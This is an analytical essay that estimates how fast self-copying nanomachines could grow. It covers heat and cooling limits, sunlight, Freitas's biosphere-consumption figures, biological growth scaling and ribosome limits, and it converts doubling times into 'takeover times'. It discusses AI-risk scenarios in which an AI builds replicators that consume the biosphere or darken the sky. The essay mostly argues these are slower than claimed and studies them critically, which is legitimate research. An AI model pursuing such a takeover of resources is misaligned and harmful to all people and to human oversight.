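### One machine and a pile of machines

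Nearly all the energy that a factory does not store in its product ends up as heat. A single small machine sheds this heat easily. A ball one micrometre wide that uses 28 kilowatts per kilogram in still air would be about a ten-thousandth of a degree warmer than its surroundings, or about a hundredth of a degree warmer at the 30-second rate.

Inside a pile, each machine's neighbours are also producing heat, and all of it has to reach the outside. For a flat layer that loses heat from both faces, the middle is hotter than the faces by

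ΔT = q d² / (8k)

where q is the heat produced per cubic metre, d is the thickness and k is the thermal conductivity. Thickness counts twice because a thicker layer produces more heat under each square metre of surface, and that heat has further to travel. The size of the machines does not appear in the formula.

Suppose the pile has the density and thermal conductivity of water, the latter about 0.6 watts per metre per degree, and its middle can be 50 degrees hotter than its faces. At 28 kilowatts per kilogram, it can then be about 3 millimetres thick. The table gives the thickness for other amounts of energy, treating all of it as heat.

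| Process | Energy used per kg | Power per kg for a one-hour copy | Thickest pile without pumped coolant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry, or wasteful molecular chemistry | 100 MJ | 28 kW | 3 mm |
| A bacterium growing on sugar | 48 MJ | 13 kW | 4 mm |
| Joining finished molecular parts | 13 MJ | 3.6 kW | 8 mm |
| Drexler's factory, heat only | 3 MJ | 0.8 kW | 17 mm |
| Nearly reversible chemistry | 0.1 MJ | 28 W | 9 cm |

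At 100 MJ per kilogram, a pile one centimetre thick would need at least 12 hours to copy itself. A pile 10 centimetres thick would need at least seven weeks, and one a metre thick at least 13 years. If the micrometre-sized machines of the running case grew back to 1,000 tonnes in a single heap about ten metres across, the heap would take centuries to double its mass. Spread three millimetres thick, the same machines would cover 34 hectares and could double their mass in an hour.

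This still assumes that something keeps the faces cool. A three-millimetre layer gives off about 40 kilowatts per square metre on each side, which running water can carry away but still air cannot. A sheet 50 degrees warmer than the still air around it loses only about 500 watts per square metre on each side, so it could be no more than about 40 micrometres thick.

Diamond conducts heat some 3,000 times better than water. A pile with the conductivity of solid diamond could be 17 centimetres thick, but its faces would have to shed more than two megawatts per square metre, about twice what a plain surface can transfer to boiling water. Real machinery would also conduct heat far less well than a solid crystal because it is full of gaps and joints.

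The commenter draws the same conclusion about shape, and adds that large machines can be spread out flat too. All the buildings, roads and machines that people have made weigh about 1.1 trillion tonnes, which would cover the Earth evenly to a depth of about two millimetres at the density of water. (The commenter says centimetres.)

### Branching coolant channels

Pumping coolant through the pile avoids the thickness limit because heat only has to reach the nearest channel. According to Freitas, heat takes about seven seconds to spread through a millimetre of water, but only seven millionths of a second through a micrometre. A factory with a coolant channel within a few micrometres of every machine could therefore be metres thick.

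Fine channels resist flow, so Drexler proposed a tree of tubes, with wide ones that carry the coolant most of the way and narrow ones that serve the machines. Such trees waste the least pumping energy when they follow Murray's law. As Freitas states it, the cube of the parent tube's radius at each fork equals the sum of the cubes of the branches' radii. If a tube splits into two equal branches, each should therefore be 79 per cent as wide as the parent. Blood vessels roughly follow this rule. Engineers also use branching patterns in ordinary hardware, and *A fractal geometry enhanced topology optimization design for high-performance liquid cooling plates* (Han, Yang and Zhang, 2026) applies them to plates that cool equipment with liquid.

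Drexler's coolant is a light, runny hydrocarbon that carries capsules of ice less than a micrometre wide. The capsules flex as the ice melts and refreezes, and their surfaces keep them from clumping. Melting ice absorbs about seven times as much heat as warming the same volume of water by ten degrees. revcomp.info's *Entropy transport (cooling) technologies* lists the capacity of Drexler's system as 10 kilowatts per square centimetre. If half the fluid is ice, removing that much heat takes a flow of about 0.65 metres a second, averaged over the whole surface. Phoenix's tabletop nanofactory uses the same fluid, according to Freitas and Merkle, and its coolant channels line up when the production modules are stacked.

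A block that copied itself in an hour at 100 MJ per kilogram could be up to 3.6 metres thick if cooling removed 10 kilowatts per square centimetre through one face. If it copied itself in 30 seconds, it could be only three centimetres thick.

Coolant only moves the heat, which must still be released somewhere. If the running case regrew to 1,000 tonnes and made its own mass every hour, it would give off 28 gigawatts. Absorbing that heat by warming river water ten degrees would take 660 cubic metres of water a second, about ten times the average flow of the Thames. If the factory made its own mass every 30 seconds, it would give off 3,300 gigawatts, about a sixth of the power people now use. An estimate of how fast a large population of small machines can grow therefore has to account for its power and cooling water, as it would for a steelworks.

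### Living on sunlight

A replicator that collects its own sunlight avoids the need for a power station, but sunlight is spread thinly. Averaged over day and night, about 200 watts reach each square metre of ground. A machine that converts a tenth of it has 20 watts of useful power per square metre. If the machine is a film of thickness d and density ρ, its own-mass time is

T = e ρ d / (20 watts per square metre)

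A film ten micrometres thick with the density of water weighs 10 grams per square metre. If making it takes 100 MJ per kilogram, a new square metre needs 1 MJ, which an existing square metre collects in about 14 hours. A rooftop solar panel weighs about a thousand times as much per square metre, so at the same power per square metre and energy per kilogram, it would take about a year and a half to collect the energy needed to make another panel.

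Width has no effect on this time. A film a metre across grows as fast as a piece of the same film a micrometre across, because each square metre collects 20 watts and weighs 10 grams in both. Being small helps a solar-powered machine only if it also makes the machine thin. If the micrometre-sized machines of the running case were powered by sunlight in a single layer, their own-mass time would be at least 83 minutes instead of 30 seconds. Thinner machines would grow faster, but a film has to be thick enough to absorb the light and to hold all the machinery that makes more film.

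Exponential growth ends once the film covers the ground, because new film then only shades the old. Output stays at 20 watts per square metre divided by 100 MJ per kilogram, or about 17 grams per square metre a day. At that rate, adding a kilogram to each square metre would take 58 days.

Linear growth can still be very fast over a large area. Starting from one gram, and ignoring the time needed to spread, the film would cover all the world's land after about 50 doublings, or 29 days. It would then make around 2.6 billion tonnes a day, more than the world's steel mills make in a year. This assumes that land, air and seawater could supply the right elements at that rate, and that people wouldn't interfere.

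### Ready-made food and the duckweed reply

The commenter who estimated the power of industry also argued that living things copy themselves quickly because they take in ready-made parts, such as amino acids. The commenter estimated that this takes about 1 MJ per kilogram, compared with 100 MJ for industry, which has to smelt rock. On this view, nanomachines could copy themselves very quickly only by eating the biosphere, and would slow down a great deal when it ran out.

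The original poster replied that plants make their own food and still double within hours or days, citing duckweed, a tiny floating plant. The commenter answered that published doubling times for duckweed run from 1.34 to 4.54 days, with only a few records slightly under a day, and that duckweed is unusually simple. It has no trunk and little root, and nearly all its cells collect light or nutrients. The commenter divided raw materials into three groups. Biomass is already partly built and can supply its own energy. Elements in air and water, mainly carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and hydrogen, take more energy to use but need little purification. Rock takes the most energy, because a machine has to break it apart to extract the few useful elements.

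Duckweed is enough to refute the strong version of the claim. It uses no ready-made organic food, yet it can double more than a hundred times faster than the full-sized factory in the running case. It also grows in a sheet about one plant thick, as the film calculation would suggest.

The figure of 1 MJ per kilogram is also too low for bacteria that live on sugar. Freitas and Merkle calculate that *E. coli* uses about three times its own weight in glucose to copy itself, or 48 MJ per kilogram, which is within a factor of about two of the industrial figure. Ready-made parts help, but the gain is threefold rather than hundredfold. *E. coli* doubles in about 20 minutes in a rich broth and in roughly an hour on sugar and salts.

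Sugar mainly provides concentrated energy. It lets a bacterium run at around ten kilowatts per kilogram of dry mass, more than any plant can get from sunlight. The pile limit still applies, so companies that grow bacteria in large tanks often ration the sugar to keep dense cultures from using oxygen faster than it can be supplied and producing heat faster than it can be removed.

The commenter's division of raw materials still holds for machines made of metal or silicon. A replicator made almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen could get its raw materials from air and water. One that needs copper, iron or silicon also has to process minerals, and its copying time would include that work.

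### How fast replicators could eat the biosphere

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, calculated how quickly replicators could turn all living matter into copies of themselves. He assumed a machine of 70 million atoms, with two arms of Drexler's design, that copies itself in about 100 seconds. Living things contain about 1.1 trillion tonnes of carbon, enough for 1.2 trillion tonnes of replicators. If nothing slowed them, the descendants of a single machine would reach that mass in about two hours.

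Freitas then considers what would slow the replicators down. Drifting on the wind at ten metres a second, they would take about 30 days to spread around the world from one starting point, but only 40 minutes from a million evenly spaced sites. Oxygen would not run out, but the need for scarce elements could slow copying. Drexler's published designs contain so much sulphur that waiting for it could make copying up to 41 times slower, although a designer could probably choose a different composition.

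Heat is the strictest of Freitas's limits. The Earth loses heat only by radiating it into space, at a rate that rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so any limit on temperature also limits the power the replicators can use. All the energy in living matter would warm the ocean by only about a hundredth of a degree, but Freitas argues that the heat would stay in the replicators and the plants they were eating, because air conducts heat poorly.

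Freitas's main example allows the Earth's average temperature to rise to 27 °C. At 100 MJ per kilogram, the replicators reach that heat limit when they weigh about 50 million tonnes, a thousandth of one per cent of all living matter. From then on they can add only a fixed mass each second, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The last 17 doublings take about seven months. If the replicators limit warming to about four degrees, which Freitas took as the threshold for immediate detection, converting all living matter takes about 20 months.

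These times are probably too long, because Freitas seems to overcount the heat. His 100 MJ is the energy for each kilogram of replicator, but his results match using 100 MJ for each kilogram of living matter, which weighs more than four times as much as the replicators it could become. The results also include heat for the whole mass in the last doubling, although only half of the replicators are made then. The resulting heat is about five times his estimate of the chemical energy in living matter. The table shows his results alongside results that count only the new replicators.

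| Average temperature allowed | Last doubling, Freitas | Last doubling, corrected | All heat-limited growth, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 °C (4 degrees of warming in his model) | 19 months | 10 weeks | 5 months |
| 27 °C | 4 months | 13 days | 4 weeks |
| 100 °C | 12 days | 2 days | 4 days |

The programmer Hal Finney made a different objection soon after the paper appeared. *Freitas on Gray Goo* (Finney 2000) points out that the 20-month figure assumes replicators meant to stay unnoticed while they eat the whole biosphere, but people would notice the biosphere disappearing. Finney also questioned the 100 MJ figure. Drexler gave it for designs that don't try to save energy, which a stealthy attacker would have every reason to do, and Freitas calculates that plants use only about 38 MJ for each kilogram of carbon they fix. Finney noted that using 10 MJ instead shortens the seven months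 to three weeks. Using the corrected heat as well shortens them to about three days.

### Dust that lives on air and light

Freitas also considered a replicator that floats in the air as dust, takes its carbon from carbon dioxide and runs on sunlight. He found that a ball with a radius of one micrometre would need around 10,000 seconds to copy itself, whether carbon or light was the limit, and that a ball a tenth as wide would need a tenth of the time. The thinness rule applies here too, because a ball's mass per square metre of shadow is proportional to its radius.

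Ultraviolet light sets the minimum size of his machine. He assumes that one broken bond disables it, so a working core 59 nanometres in radius needs a graphite shield 215 nanometres thick, which makes up about 99 per cent of the machine's mass. With this shield, the dust copies itself in about 46 minutes and blocks out the sun after two days. It then grows at a constant rate, because no more light is available, and uses up the carbon in the air 72 days later.

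The two-day figure leaves out the time the dust takes to spread. Wind would take about a month to spread it from one release point, so a blackout within days would need around a hundred or more release sites.

Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* describes machines that darken the sky "while also consuming the entire biosphere". Freitas's calculations are for two different machines. The dust that darkens the sky in two days takes its carbon from the air, while the replicators that eat living matter are constrained by the heat limit.

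Yudkowsky and Soares also give a reason to think his dust is too slow. They say Drexler's assumption that one radiation strike disables a machine was false, and that he adopted it only to be cautious. Without the shield, the core alone would copy itself in about ten minutes, if a ball that small could still absorb its share of the light. It would block out the sun in about 11 hours, again ignoring the time to spread. They give a range of three hours to thirty days for consuming the biosphere because Freitas's cautious assumptions bias the estimate in different directions.

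Thirty days is close to the corrected heat limit at 27 °C and 100 MJ per kilogram. Three hours is much harder to reach, because even if the Earth's surface came close to boiling, the replicators could use no more than about 3 MJ per kilogram, roughly a thirtieth of what Freitas assumed. If they started from a single machine, as Yudkowsky and Soares specify, they would also have to cross 20,000 kilometres in that time, at an average of about 1,900 metres a second. Wind could not carry them that fast, so they would have to travel by rocket.

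## Compare with the growth rates of living things

The growth rates of organisms already reflect the combined effects of slow chemistry, viscous drag, energy supply and waste heat, which the earlier checks corrected for one at a time. Organisms also span an enormous range of sizes, so if being small makes self-copying fast, a comparison of bacteria, insects and elephants should show it.

### The quarter-power trend

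Freitas and Merkle plotted replication time against mass for 126 species and nine artificial systems, some real and some only proposed. The masses span nearly 20 orders of magnitude. The line they fitted is

t = 17.8 million seconds × M^(1/4)

where M is the mass in kilograms. By this formula, a one-kilogram organism takes about seven months to reproduce, and one 10,000 times heavier takes ten times as long. Biologists call this kind of trend a quarter-power law. The table compares the line with round textbook figures for four organisms.

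| Organism | Mass | Time on the fitted line | Observed time to reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | 10^-15 kg | 53 minutes | 20 minutes in rich broth |
| Fruit fly | 1 mg | 6.5 days | 7 days from egg to adult at 29 °C |
| Cow | 500 kg | 2.7 years | 2 years to the first calf |
| African elephant | 5 tonnes | 4.7 years | 12 years to the first calf |

The line is accurate to within a factor of three for all four organisms, which is impressive given that their masses differ by a factor of five billion billion. It does worse for some species. A 70-kilogram mammal should reproduce after about 20 months, but people take more than ten times as long.

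The artificial systems on the plot are weaker evidence. A lunar factory that NASA studied in the early 1980s would weigh 100 tonnes and copy itself in a year, while the trend line predicts ten years. Freitas's design for a self-copying space probe would weigh 443 tonnes and take 54 years, while the line predicts 15. Freitas and Merkle say both lie close to the trend, which is fair given the wide range the plot covers. But nobody has built either, so the figures reflect only the designers' assumptions. Researchers did build a LEGO robot that copies itself, but it does so far faster than the line predicts because it is so simple. A molecular assembler that Merkle and Freitas designed would have to run at least 1,000 times faster to match organisms of its size.

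Under the quarter-power law, as in Hall's fourth-root design, the millionfold shrink in the running case cuts the own-mass time from a year to 17 minutes rather than 30 seconds.

At 1,000 tonnes, the line gives 18 years, so a factory that makes its own mass in one year is 18 times faster than an organism of the same mass. The 17-minute figure uses only the slope of the line and assumes that a replicator of a billionth of a gram would keep this 18-fold advantage. The line gives about five hours at that mass.

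### Supply networks and their critics

Reproduction time is connected to energy use. An animal's total energy use grows roughly as M^(3/4), where M is its body mass (Kleiber's law), so its energy use per kilogram falls roughly as M^(-1/4). An elephant therefore needs longer than a mouse to gather the energy for each kilogram of new tissue.

In 1997 Geoffrey West, James Brown and Brian Enquist proposed what is still the leading explanation. It starts from the branching vessels that carry blood or sap, and a simplified version goes as follows:

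- The smallest vessels are the same size in every species, so total energy use is proportional to their number, N.
- The network has to reach every part of the body. If each vessel splits in two, the branches must then be about 0.79 times as long as their parent.
- The total cross-section of the vessels stays the same at each fork, so each branch is about 0.71 times as wide as its parent.
- The volume of blood is the total cross-section, proportional to N, times the length of the path, proportional to N^(1/3). Blood volume therefore grows as N^(4/3).
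- Blood makes up a fixed share of body mass, so M grows as N^(4/3), and energy use grows as M^(3/4).

Hall's tree of pipes, which made a factory's copying time grow as the fourth root of its mass, uses the same two ratios.

The result depends on the third step. In small vessels, where the flow is smooth and viscous, the network that needs the least energy follows Murray's law, and each branch is 0.79 times as wide as its parent. Every level of the network then holds the same volume of blood, and energy use is nearly proportional to mass. *Re-examination of the "3/4-law" of Metabolism* makes this objection and adds that the theory's calculations do not require a fractal network. *The Dynamic Origin of Kleiber's Law* (2026) accepts that the exponent depends on how vessels narrow at each fork. It treats the network as setting the maximum supply, and an animal's cells can use less than that.

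Other critics objected that a fixed supply network cannot explain how an animal raises its energy use during exercise. The network theorists replied in *Red herrings and rotten fish* that the limit applies to animals of different sizes in the same state. They compared animals to car engines, which produce more power the larger they are, although a driver can vary an engine's power by changing the fuel supply. This answers the objection about exercise, but not the evidence about the exponent. Glazier (2022), in *Variable metabolic scaling breaks the law*, cites hundreds of studies in which the exponent varies systematically, and argues that evolution adjusts it within broad physical limits.

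The explanation matters because a factory need not share an animal's constraints. Its designer can choose how much of its mass to use for pipes, and can supply materials from many sides instead of through one central pump like a heart.

### Growth rates with a shallower slope

The largest recent comparison of growth rates, *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size* (Lynch, Trickovic and Kempes, 2022), found a weaker effect of size than theories based on surface area or supply networks predict. It covers the maximum growth rates of individual organisms in 934 taxa, adjusted to 20 °C. Among organisms with complex cells, maximum growth rate falls as about M^(-0.2) in those that eat food, from amoebas to molluscs, and as about M^(-0.1) in those that live on light. The theories predict exponents between -1/4 and -1/3.

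The table applies these slopes to the running case. The factory starts heavier than any whale, so every row but the first extrapolates a biological trend beyond its data.

| Rule for own-mass time | Gain for a millionfold shrink | Factory's own-mass time |
|---|---|---|
| M^(1/3), constant speed | 1,000,000 | 30 seconds |
| M^(1/4), quarter-power law | 32,000 | 17 minutes |
| M^(0.2), complex organisms that eat | 4,000 | 2.2 hours |
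| M^(0.1), complex organisms that use light | 63 | 6 days |

Lynch and colleagues also drew a rough upper boundary for the data on complex organisms that eat food. At a dry mass of a billionth of a gram, the mass of the shrunken factory, this boundary corresponds to a doubling time of just under two hours at 20 °C.

Lynch and colleagues explain the slope by genetics. Natural selection cannot remove a slightly harmful mutation when chance affects its spread more than the harm does. Large species tend to have smaller breeding populations, where chance matters more, so they would accumulate more mutations that slightly slow their growth. Lynch and colleagues support this with simulations and data on mutations, but say they cannot yet predict the slope from it. If they are right, part of the slowness of large organisms is a failure of evolution that an engineer could avoid. Avoiding it would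 also help a full-sized factory, leaving less to gain from shrinking it.

### Growth within the microbes

The trend does not hold among bacteria, the organisms closest in size to the machines in AI risk scenarios. Lynch and colleagues found that larger bacteria grow faster, with growth roughly doubling for every tenfold increase in mass, though size explains only 12 per cent of the variation. *Cell size, genome size, and maximum growth rate are near-independent dimensions* (Westoby, Nielsen and colleagues, 2021) compared 519 species of bacteria and archaea, a second group of simple cells, and found that cell diameter explained less than 0.1 per cent of the variation in maximum growth rate. Most of the diameters were between 0.2 and 3 micrometres, a range over which the constant-speed law predicts a fifteenfold difference in speed.

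Some earlier studies had also found that larger bacteria grow faster, and Westoby and colleagues attribute their disagreement with those studies mainly to which species each included. The measurements add uncertainty too, because according to *Life's Energy and Information*, researchers often measure the metabolism of a gram of bacteria and take the cell size from another source. Still, neither Lynch's comparison nor Westoby's found that smaller bacteria grow faster, though Westoby and colleagues found a weak tendency for the fastest growers to be medium-sized.

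Marañón, Cermeño and colleagues (2013), in *Unimodal size scaling of phytoplankton growth*, avoided the measurement problem by growing 22 species of marine plankton under the same light and temperature, and measuring size and growth in the same cultures. Growth peaked in cells of about 100 cubic micrometres, or some six micrometres across:

| Species | Cell volume (cubic micrometres) | Doubling time |
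|---|---|---|
| *Prochlorococcus* | 0.12 | 2.5 days |
| *Phaeodactylum tricornutum* | 93 | 16 hours |
| *Coscinodiscus wailesii* | 2.5 million | 2.8 days |

The smallest and largest cells differ twenty-million-fold in volume and grow at almost the same rate.

Marañón and colleagues also tested the idea, which Forethought uses, that small things grow faster because they have more surface relative to their volume for absorbing material. If surface were the limit, a cell's maximum rate of nitrogen uptake would scale with its volume to the power 2/3. The measured exponent was 0.97, so small cells took up nitrogen about as fast per unit of volume as large ones. Extra surface does help when food is scarce, since Westoby and colleagues note that smaller cells can sustain themselves on thinner nutrients, but it does not make cells grow faster when food is plentiful.

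### Costs that do not shrink

Small cells are at a disadvantage because some of their parts cannot shrink in proportion. The membrane is the same few nanometres thick in every cell, so its share of the cell's mass scales as 1/L. Westoby and colleagues cite a calculation that membranes make up more than 30 per cent of a cell's dry mass at a radius of half a micrometre.

A genome of a given size also takes up a larger share of a smaller cell. *E. coli*'s DNA makes up about 2 per cent of its dry mass, but the same DNA in a cell a tenth as heavy would make up about a fifth. A cell can shed genes, but it loses whatever functions they served. *Metabolic-network-driven analysis of bacterial ecological strategies* found that bacteria that live only inside a host have small genomes and grow slowly, but it found no link between genome size and growth speed among the other species.

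Cells also spend energy to stay alive. *Growth, metabolic partitioning, and the size of microorganisms* (Kempes, Dutkiewicz and Follows, 2011) fits a model that divides a cell's energy between growth and upkeep. In bacteria, the share left for growth falls as cells get smaller and reaches zero at about 1.6 × 10^-14 grams, roughly a sixtieth of the mass of *E. coli*. A designed replicator would also need a wall, instructions and repairs. Its designer could choose thinner walls or broadcast the instructions to it, but at some size these needs would outweigh any gain from faster parts.

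### The ribosome limit

Every cell makes its proteins with ribosomes, and the proteins in a ribosome come from other ribosomes. The own-mass formula for a machine that adds one part per cycle therefore applies to them directly. The protein in a bacterial ribosome contains about 7,400 amino acids, and a fast ribosome adds about 20 a second, so it needs

7,400 / 20 = 370 seconds

or about six minutes, to make the protein for one more ribosome. Until then it has made no other protein at all. (A ribosome also contains RNA, which other machinery makes.)

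A ribosome working alone would take six minutes to copy itself. A large group sharing the work could double in 0.69 times that, a little over four minutes, if each new ribosome started work at once. *Costs of ribosomal RNA stabilization affect ribosome composition at maximum growth rate* cites a theory that selection for fast self-copying explains why ribosomes consist of many proteins of similar length. New ribosomes need time to assemble, but *Ribosome self-assembly leads to overlapping reproduction cycles and increases growth rate* (2018) shows that the old ones can start the next batch in the meantime.

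A real cell also has to make everything else. If a fraction φ of the protein that a cell makes goes into ribosomes, its doubling time is at least

0.69 × 370 seconds / φ

*E. coli* has to put at least 21 per cent of its protein into ribosomes to double in 20 minutes. *Vibrio natriegens*, the fastest-growing bacterium known, doubles in 9.4 minutes in rich broth, according to *High-cell-density fed-batch cultivations of Vibrio natriegens*. To grow that fast, it would have to put about 45 per cent of its protein into ribosomes, unless they work faster than 20 amino acids a second. *Cell-Free Protein Synthesis From Fast-Growing Vibrio natriegens* reports 115,000 ribosomes per cell at a doubling time of about 15 minutes, compared with 70,000 in *E. coli* at 25 minutes.

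*Self-reproduction and doubling time limits of different cellular subsystems* (Abner, Šverns and colleagues, 2023) calculates how the minimum doubling time rises as a model cell gains the parts it needs. Ribosomal protein alone takes six minutes to double. Adding the enzymes that make amino acids raises this to 16 minutes, and adding RNA raises it to 19. A complete simple cell takes 41 minutes if it makes its own ingredients and 16 if it absorbs them ready-made. *V. natriegens* doubles in less than 16 minutes, so the model's figures are not hard limits for every bacterium.

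*E. coli* doubles in 20 minutes, even though it needs about 40 to copy its chromosome. Ramming, Stukenberg and colleagues (2024) explain in *Rationally designed chromosome fusion does not prevent rapid growth of Vibrio natriegens* that it starts new rounds of copying before the last one ends, so each daughter cell inherits DNA that is already partly copied. A factory could overlap its slow steps in the same way, but this would not get it past the ribosome limit, which is a limit on output per machine.

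None of these quantities depends on the size of the cell, which helps explain why shrinking a bacterium does not speed it up. Better organisation would not help much either, because a cell made only of ribosomal protein would double only about twice as fast as *V. natriegens*. Lynch and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with more cautious numbers. They double the protein count to include helpers and use an average speed of 12 amino acids a second, which gives a limit of about 21 minutes. They find that the fastest bacteria reach this limit at 20 °C. The claim that evolution is a poor engineer is therefore weak when applied to bacterial growth. A faster replicator would need a different tool, one that is lighter for its output or has quicker chemistry.

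Physics allows faster chemistry than the ribosome's. Mehta and Kondev (2025), in *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?*, estimate the minimum doubling time from the rate at which molecules meet and the energy barrier they must cross to react. A barrier of 0.5 electronvolts gives about 480 seconds, close to the fastest bacteria. A barrier of 0.4 electronvolts gives about 10 seconds, and 1 electronvolt gives about 3,000 years. The estimate is too sensitive to the energy barrier to set a useful upper limit on growth rate, but it shows that the six-minute figure applies to the ribosome, not to self-copying in general.

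### The fastest measured doublings

Organisms that make their own food grow more slowly than *V. natriegens*, but some still double in under two hours. The fastest-growing alga on record is *Chlorella ohadii*, from the desert soils of the Negev. *Constraint-based metabolic modeling reveals metabolic properties underpinning the unprecedented growth* puts its doubling time at about 1.4 hours, and *Extending the limits of algal growth and stress resilience* gives a range of 1.5 to 2.5 hours. A relative, *Chlorella sorokiniana*, doubled in 1.8 hours under extreme light with plentiful carbon dioxide, according to *Distinctions in photochemistry between Chlorella ohadii and Chlorella sorokiniana*. For duckweeds, the trend that Lynch and colleagues fitted to seven species implies a doubling time of two to three days at 20 °C, which is within the range of published records.

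| Organism | What it lives on | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| *Vibrio natriegens* | rich broth | 9.4 minutes |
| *E. coli* | rich broth | 20 minutes |
| *Chlorella ohadii* | light, carbon dioxide, minerals | 1.4 hours |
| Fruit fly | yeast and fruit | about 1 day (calculated) |
| Duckweed | light, carbon dioxide, minerals | 1.3 days |
| Rat | grain and scraps | 6 weeks |

The quarter-power figure of 17 minutes for the shrunken factory falls between the two bacteria.

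### Flies and rats as guides to machines

The fly and rat figures come from Forethought, which uses them to estimate how fast self-copying machines could ever double. It excludes bacteria as too simple to go on to build complex machines, and looks for the fastest-breeding animals with brains. A fruit fly takes seven days to grow from egg to adult and can lay 100 eggs a day, so two flies could become about 200 in eight days, a doubling every 1.2 days if every egg survives. Forethought thinks flies may be too limited to rebuild an economy, so it offers rats as a more conservative case. It concludes that doubling in days or weeks is a reasonable upper bound on speed.

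Having a brain is a poor test for choosing which animals to compare with replicators. Forethought itself suggests that AI systems could send instructions to the replicators from outside, in which case the replicators would need little intelligence of their own. If a brain did qualify an animal, an elephant would qualify at least as well as a rat, and elephant populations take about ten years to double even in good conditions, so the estimated growth rate would depend largely on the species chosen.

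The examples also don't fully support the estimate. Flies show that something with a brain can double in about a day, but not that nothing with a brain could double faster. They also don't show that a general-purpose factory could double in a day, because flies make only flies. Forethought partly concedes this when it notes that nobody can write instructions for a fruit fly as they can for a computer chip. Food is another limit, since a rat population can keep doubling every six weeks only if its grain supply, which the rats don't produce, doubles as fast.

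Forethought's instinct that versatile machines would copy themselves more slowly than bacteria is better supported. Abner and colleagues found that a cell's minimum doubling time depends more on how many kinds of component it has than on its total number of components. In their model, every extra chemical step that all the cell's amino acids must pass through adds about three seconds to the doubling time, and the 200 steps of amino acid synthesis add ten minutes. A factory able to make every machine in an economy would need far more kinds of step, though most would handle only a small share of its material and so add proportionally less time.

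Freitas and Merkle, by contrast, treat living things as the minimum performance to expect from machines. They think nanotechnology-based replicators could be 10 to 100 times more efficient than organisms of the same size, though they would use more power per kilogram. A machine the size of *E. coli* would then copy itself in 12 seconds to two minutes. But their own assembler design, which is more concrete evidence, is a thousand times slower than living things. Days or weeks is a sensible guess for how long versatile machinery would take to copy itself, but the actual time could be shorter or longer.

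### Growth outside the laboratory

Nearly all the records above come from cultures in which people supplied the food, warmth or light and kept out competitors. *The distribution of bacterial doubling times in the wild* (Gibson, Wilson and colleagues, 2018) estimates how often bacteria divide in nature. It divides the number of mutations a species accumulates each year in the wild by the number that arise per generation in the laboratory, which gives generations per year.

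| Species | Laboratory | Wild |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | 20 minutes | 15 hours |
| *Salmonella enterica* | 30 minutes | 25 hours |
| *Staphylococcus aureus* | 24 minutes | 1.9 hours |
| *Vibrio cholerae* | 40 minutes | 1.1 hours |

Gibson and colleagues estimate that the median doubling time across all bacteria is about seven hours in the wild, compared with three in the laboratory. Their method assumes that mutations arise at the same rate per generation in both places. Stressed bacteria probably mutate more, which would make the true doubling times in the wild even longer. Selection against harmful mutations would make them shorter, but by their estimate it changes the result by only about 37 per cent.

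Growth almost stops where energy is very scarce. Mehta and Kondev calculate a doubling time of about six weeks for some bacteria that live on traces of nitrite, and 1 to 100 years for bacteria deep in the ocean crust, which fits field estimates. These cells are about as small as *E. coli* but grow many thousands of times more slowly because of their surroundings.

Even the figures for growth in the wild overstate how fast populations grow, because they include divisions but not deaths. If every *E. coli* cell survived and divided every 15 hours, the descendants of one cell would outweigh all other living matter in about nine weeks. Instead, viruses and predators kill most of the new cells, or the food runs out. A free-living replicator built by an AI might have no natural predators at first, but it would still have to get its materials and energy from the same places.

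## Turn a doubling time into a takeover time

Before the checks, the shrunken factory's own-mass time was 30 seconds. The table shows each check's effect on that figure and the assumption behind the check.

| Check | Factory's own-mass time | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 seconds | Parts still move at a metre a second |
| Speed law | 5 minutes | Motors supply at most 1,000 watts per kilogram |
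| Whole factory | 5 minutes | Only a tenth of the mass places parts |
| Machines already built | 22 minutes to 20 days | The trend from full-size to small robots continues down to a micrometre |
| Adhesion | 1 minute | Grippers spend half of each cycle opening and closing |
| Wear | never | Machines fail after 290,000 cycles, as Sandia's microengines did near resonance |
| Molecular machines | 30 minutes | They make the pieces at 1,000 cycles a second and form a tenth of the factory |
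| Heat | 12 hours | A pile one centimetre thick, 100 MJ per kilogram, no pumped coolant |
| Sunlight | 83 minutes | A single layer of machines that turns a tenth of the light into useful power |
| Living things | 17 minutes to 6 days | Own-mass time follows one of the measured biological trends |

Several rows describe the same delay in different ways, so multiplying them would count it twice. A builder who solves the wear problem, supplies prepared molecules and pumps coolant through the factory avoids the limits in the heat and sunlight rows. The molecular machines are then the slowest step, at half an hour, or five hours if they make up only one per cent of the factory. Machinery that finds its own materials and makes a wide range of products needs far more equipment that doesn't add to output. The best guess for that kind of machinery was days or weeks. An hour, a day and a week therefore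 cover most of the plausible range, if anyone can build the machines at all.

### Counting the doublings

A population with doubling time D grows from mass M₁ to mass M₂ in

t = D × log₂(M₂ / M₁)

One machine in the shrunken factory weighs a picogram, about as much as an *E. coli* cell. Growing from that mass to a billion tonnes, roughly half the world's annual steel output, means multiplying it by 10^27, which takes about 90 doublings. The table gives the time for that seed and for larger starting stocks.

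| Starting stock | Doublings to a billion tonnes | 1 hour each | 1 day each | 1 week each | 5 weeks each | 1 year each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 picogram | 90 | 4 days | 3 months | 21 months | 9 years | 90 years |
| 1 kilogram | 40 | 40 hours | 40 days | 9 months | 4 years | 40 years |
| 1,000 tonnes | 20 | 20 hours | 20 days | 5 months | 2 years | 20 years |
| 100 million tonnes | 3.3 | 3 hours | 3 days | 3 weeks | 4 months | 3 years |

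A large industry can therefore compete with a much faster copier. If 100 million tonnes of automated machinery doubled every year, a picogram seed would have to double at least every 13 days to reach a billion tonnes first. If the machinery doubled every four months, the seed would have to double every 4.5 days.

The target mass makes little difference to the seed's takeover time, because lowering it to a million tonnes removes only 10 of the 90 doublings. Most of the doublings also go unseen, since the first 50 produce only about a kilogram. At one doubling a day, growing from a kilogram to 1,000 tonnes then takes 20 days.

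At the faster rates, the last doublings are the hardest to believe because they need so much energy. The final one adds half a billion tonnes. At 100 MJ per kilogram, that would take about 700 times the power people now use if done in an hour, and about 30 times if done in a day. The four-day figure in the table therefore requires either chemistry that uses far less energy than industry's or much slower final doublings. The solar film from the energy check would need about seven weeks for its 90 doublings, plus the time to spread.

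### Estimates for larger machines

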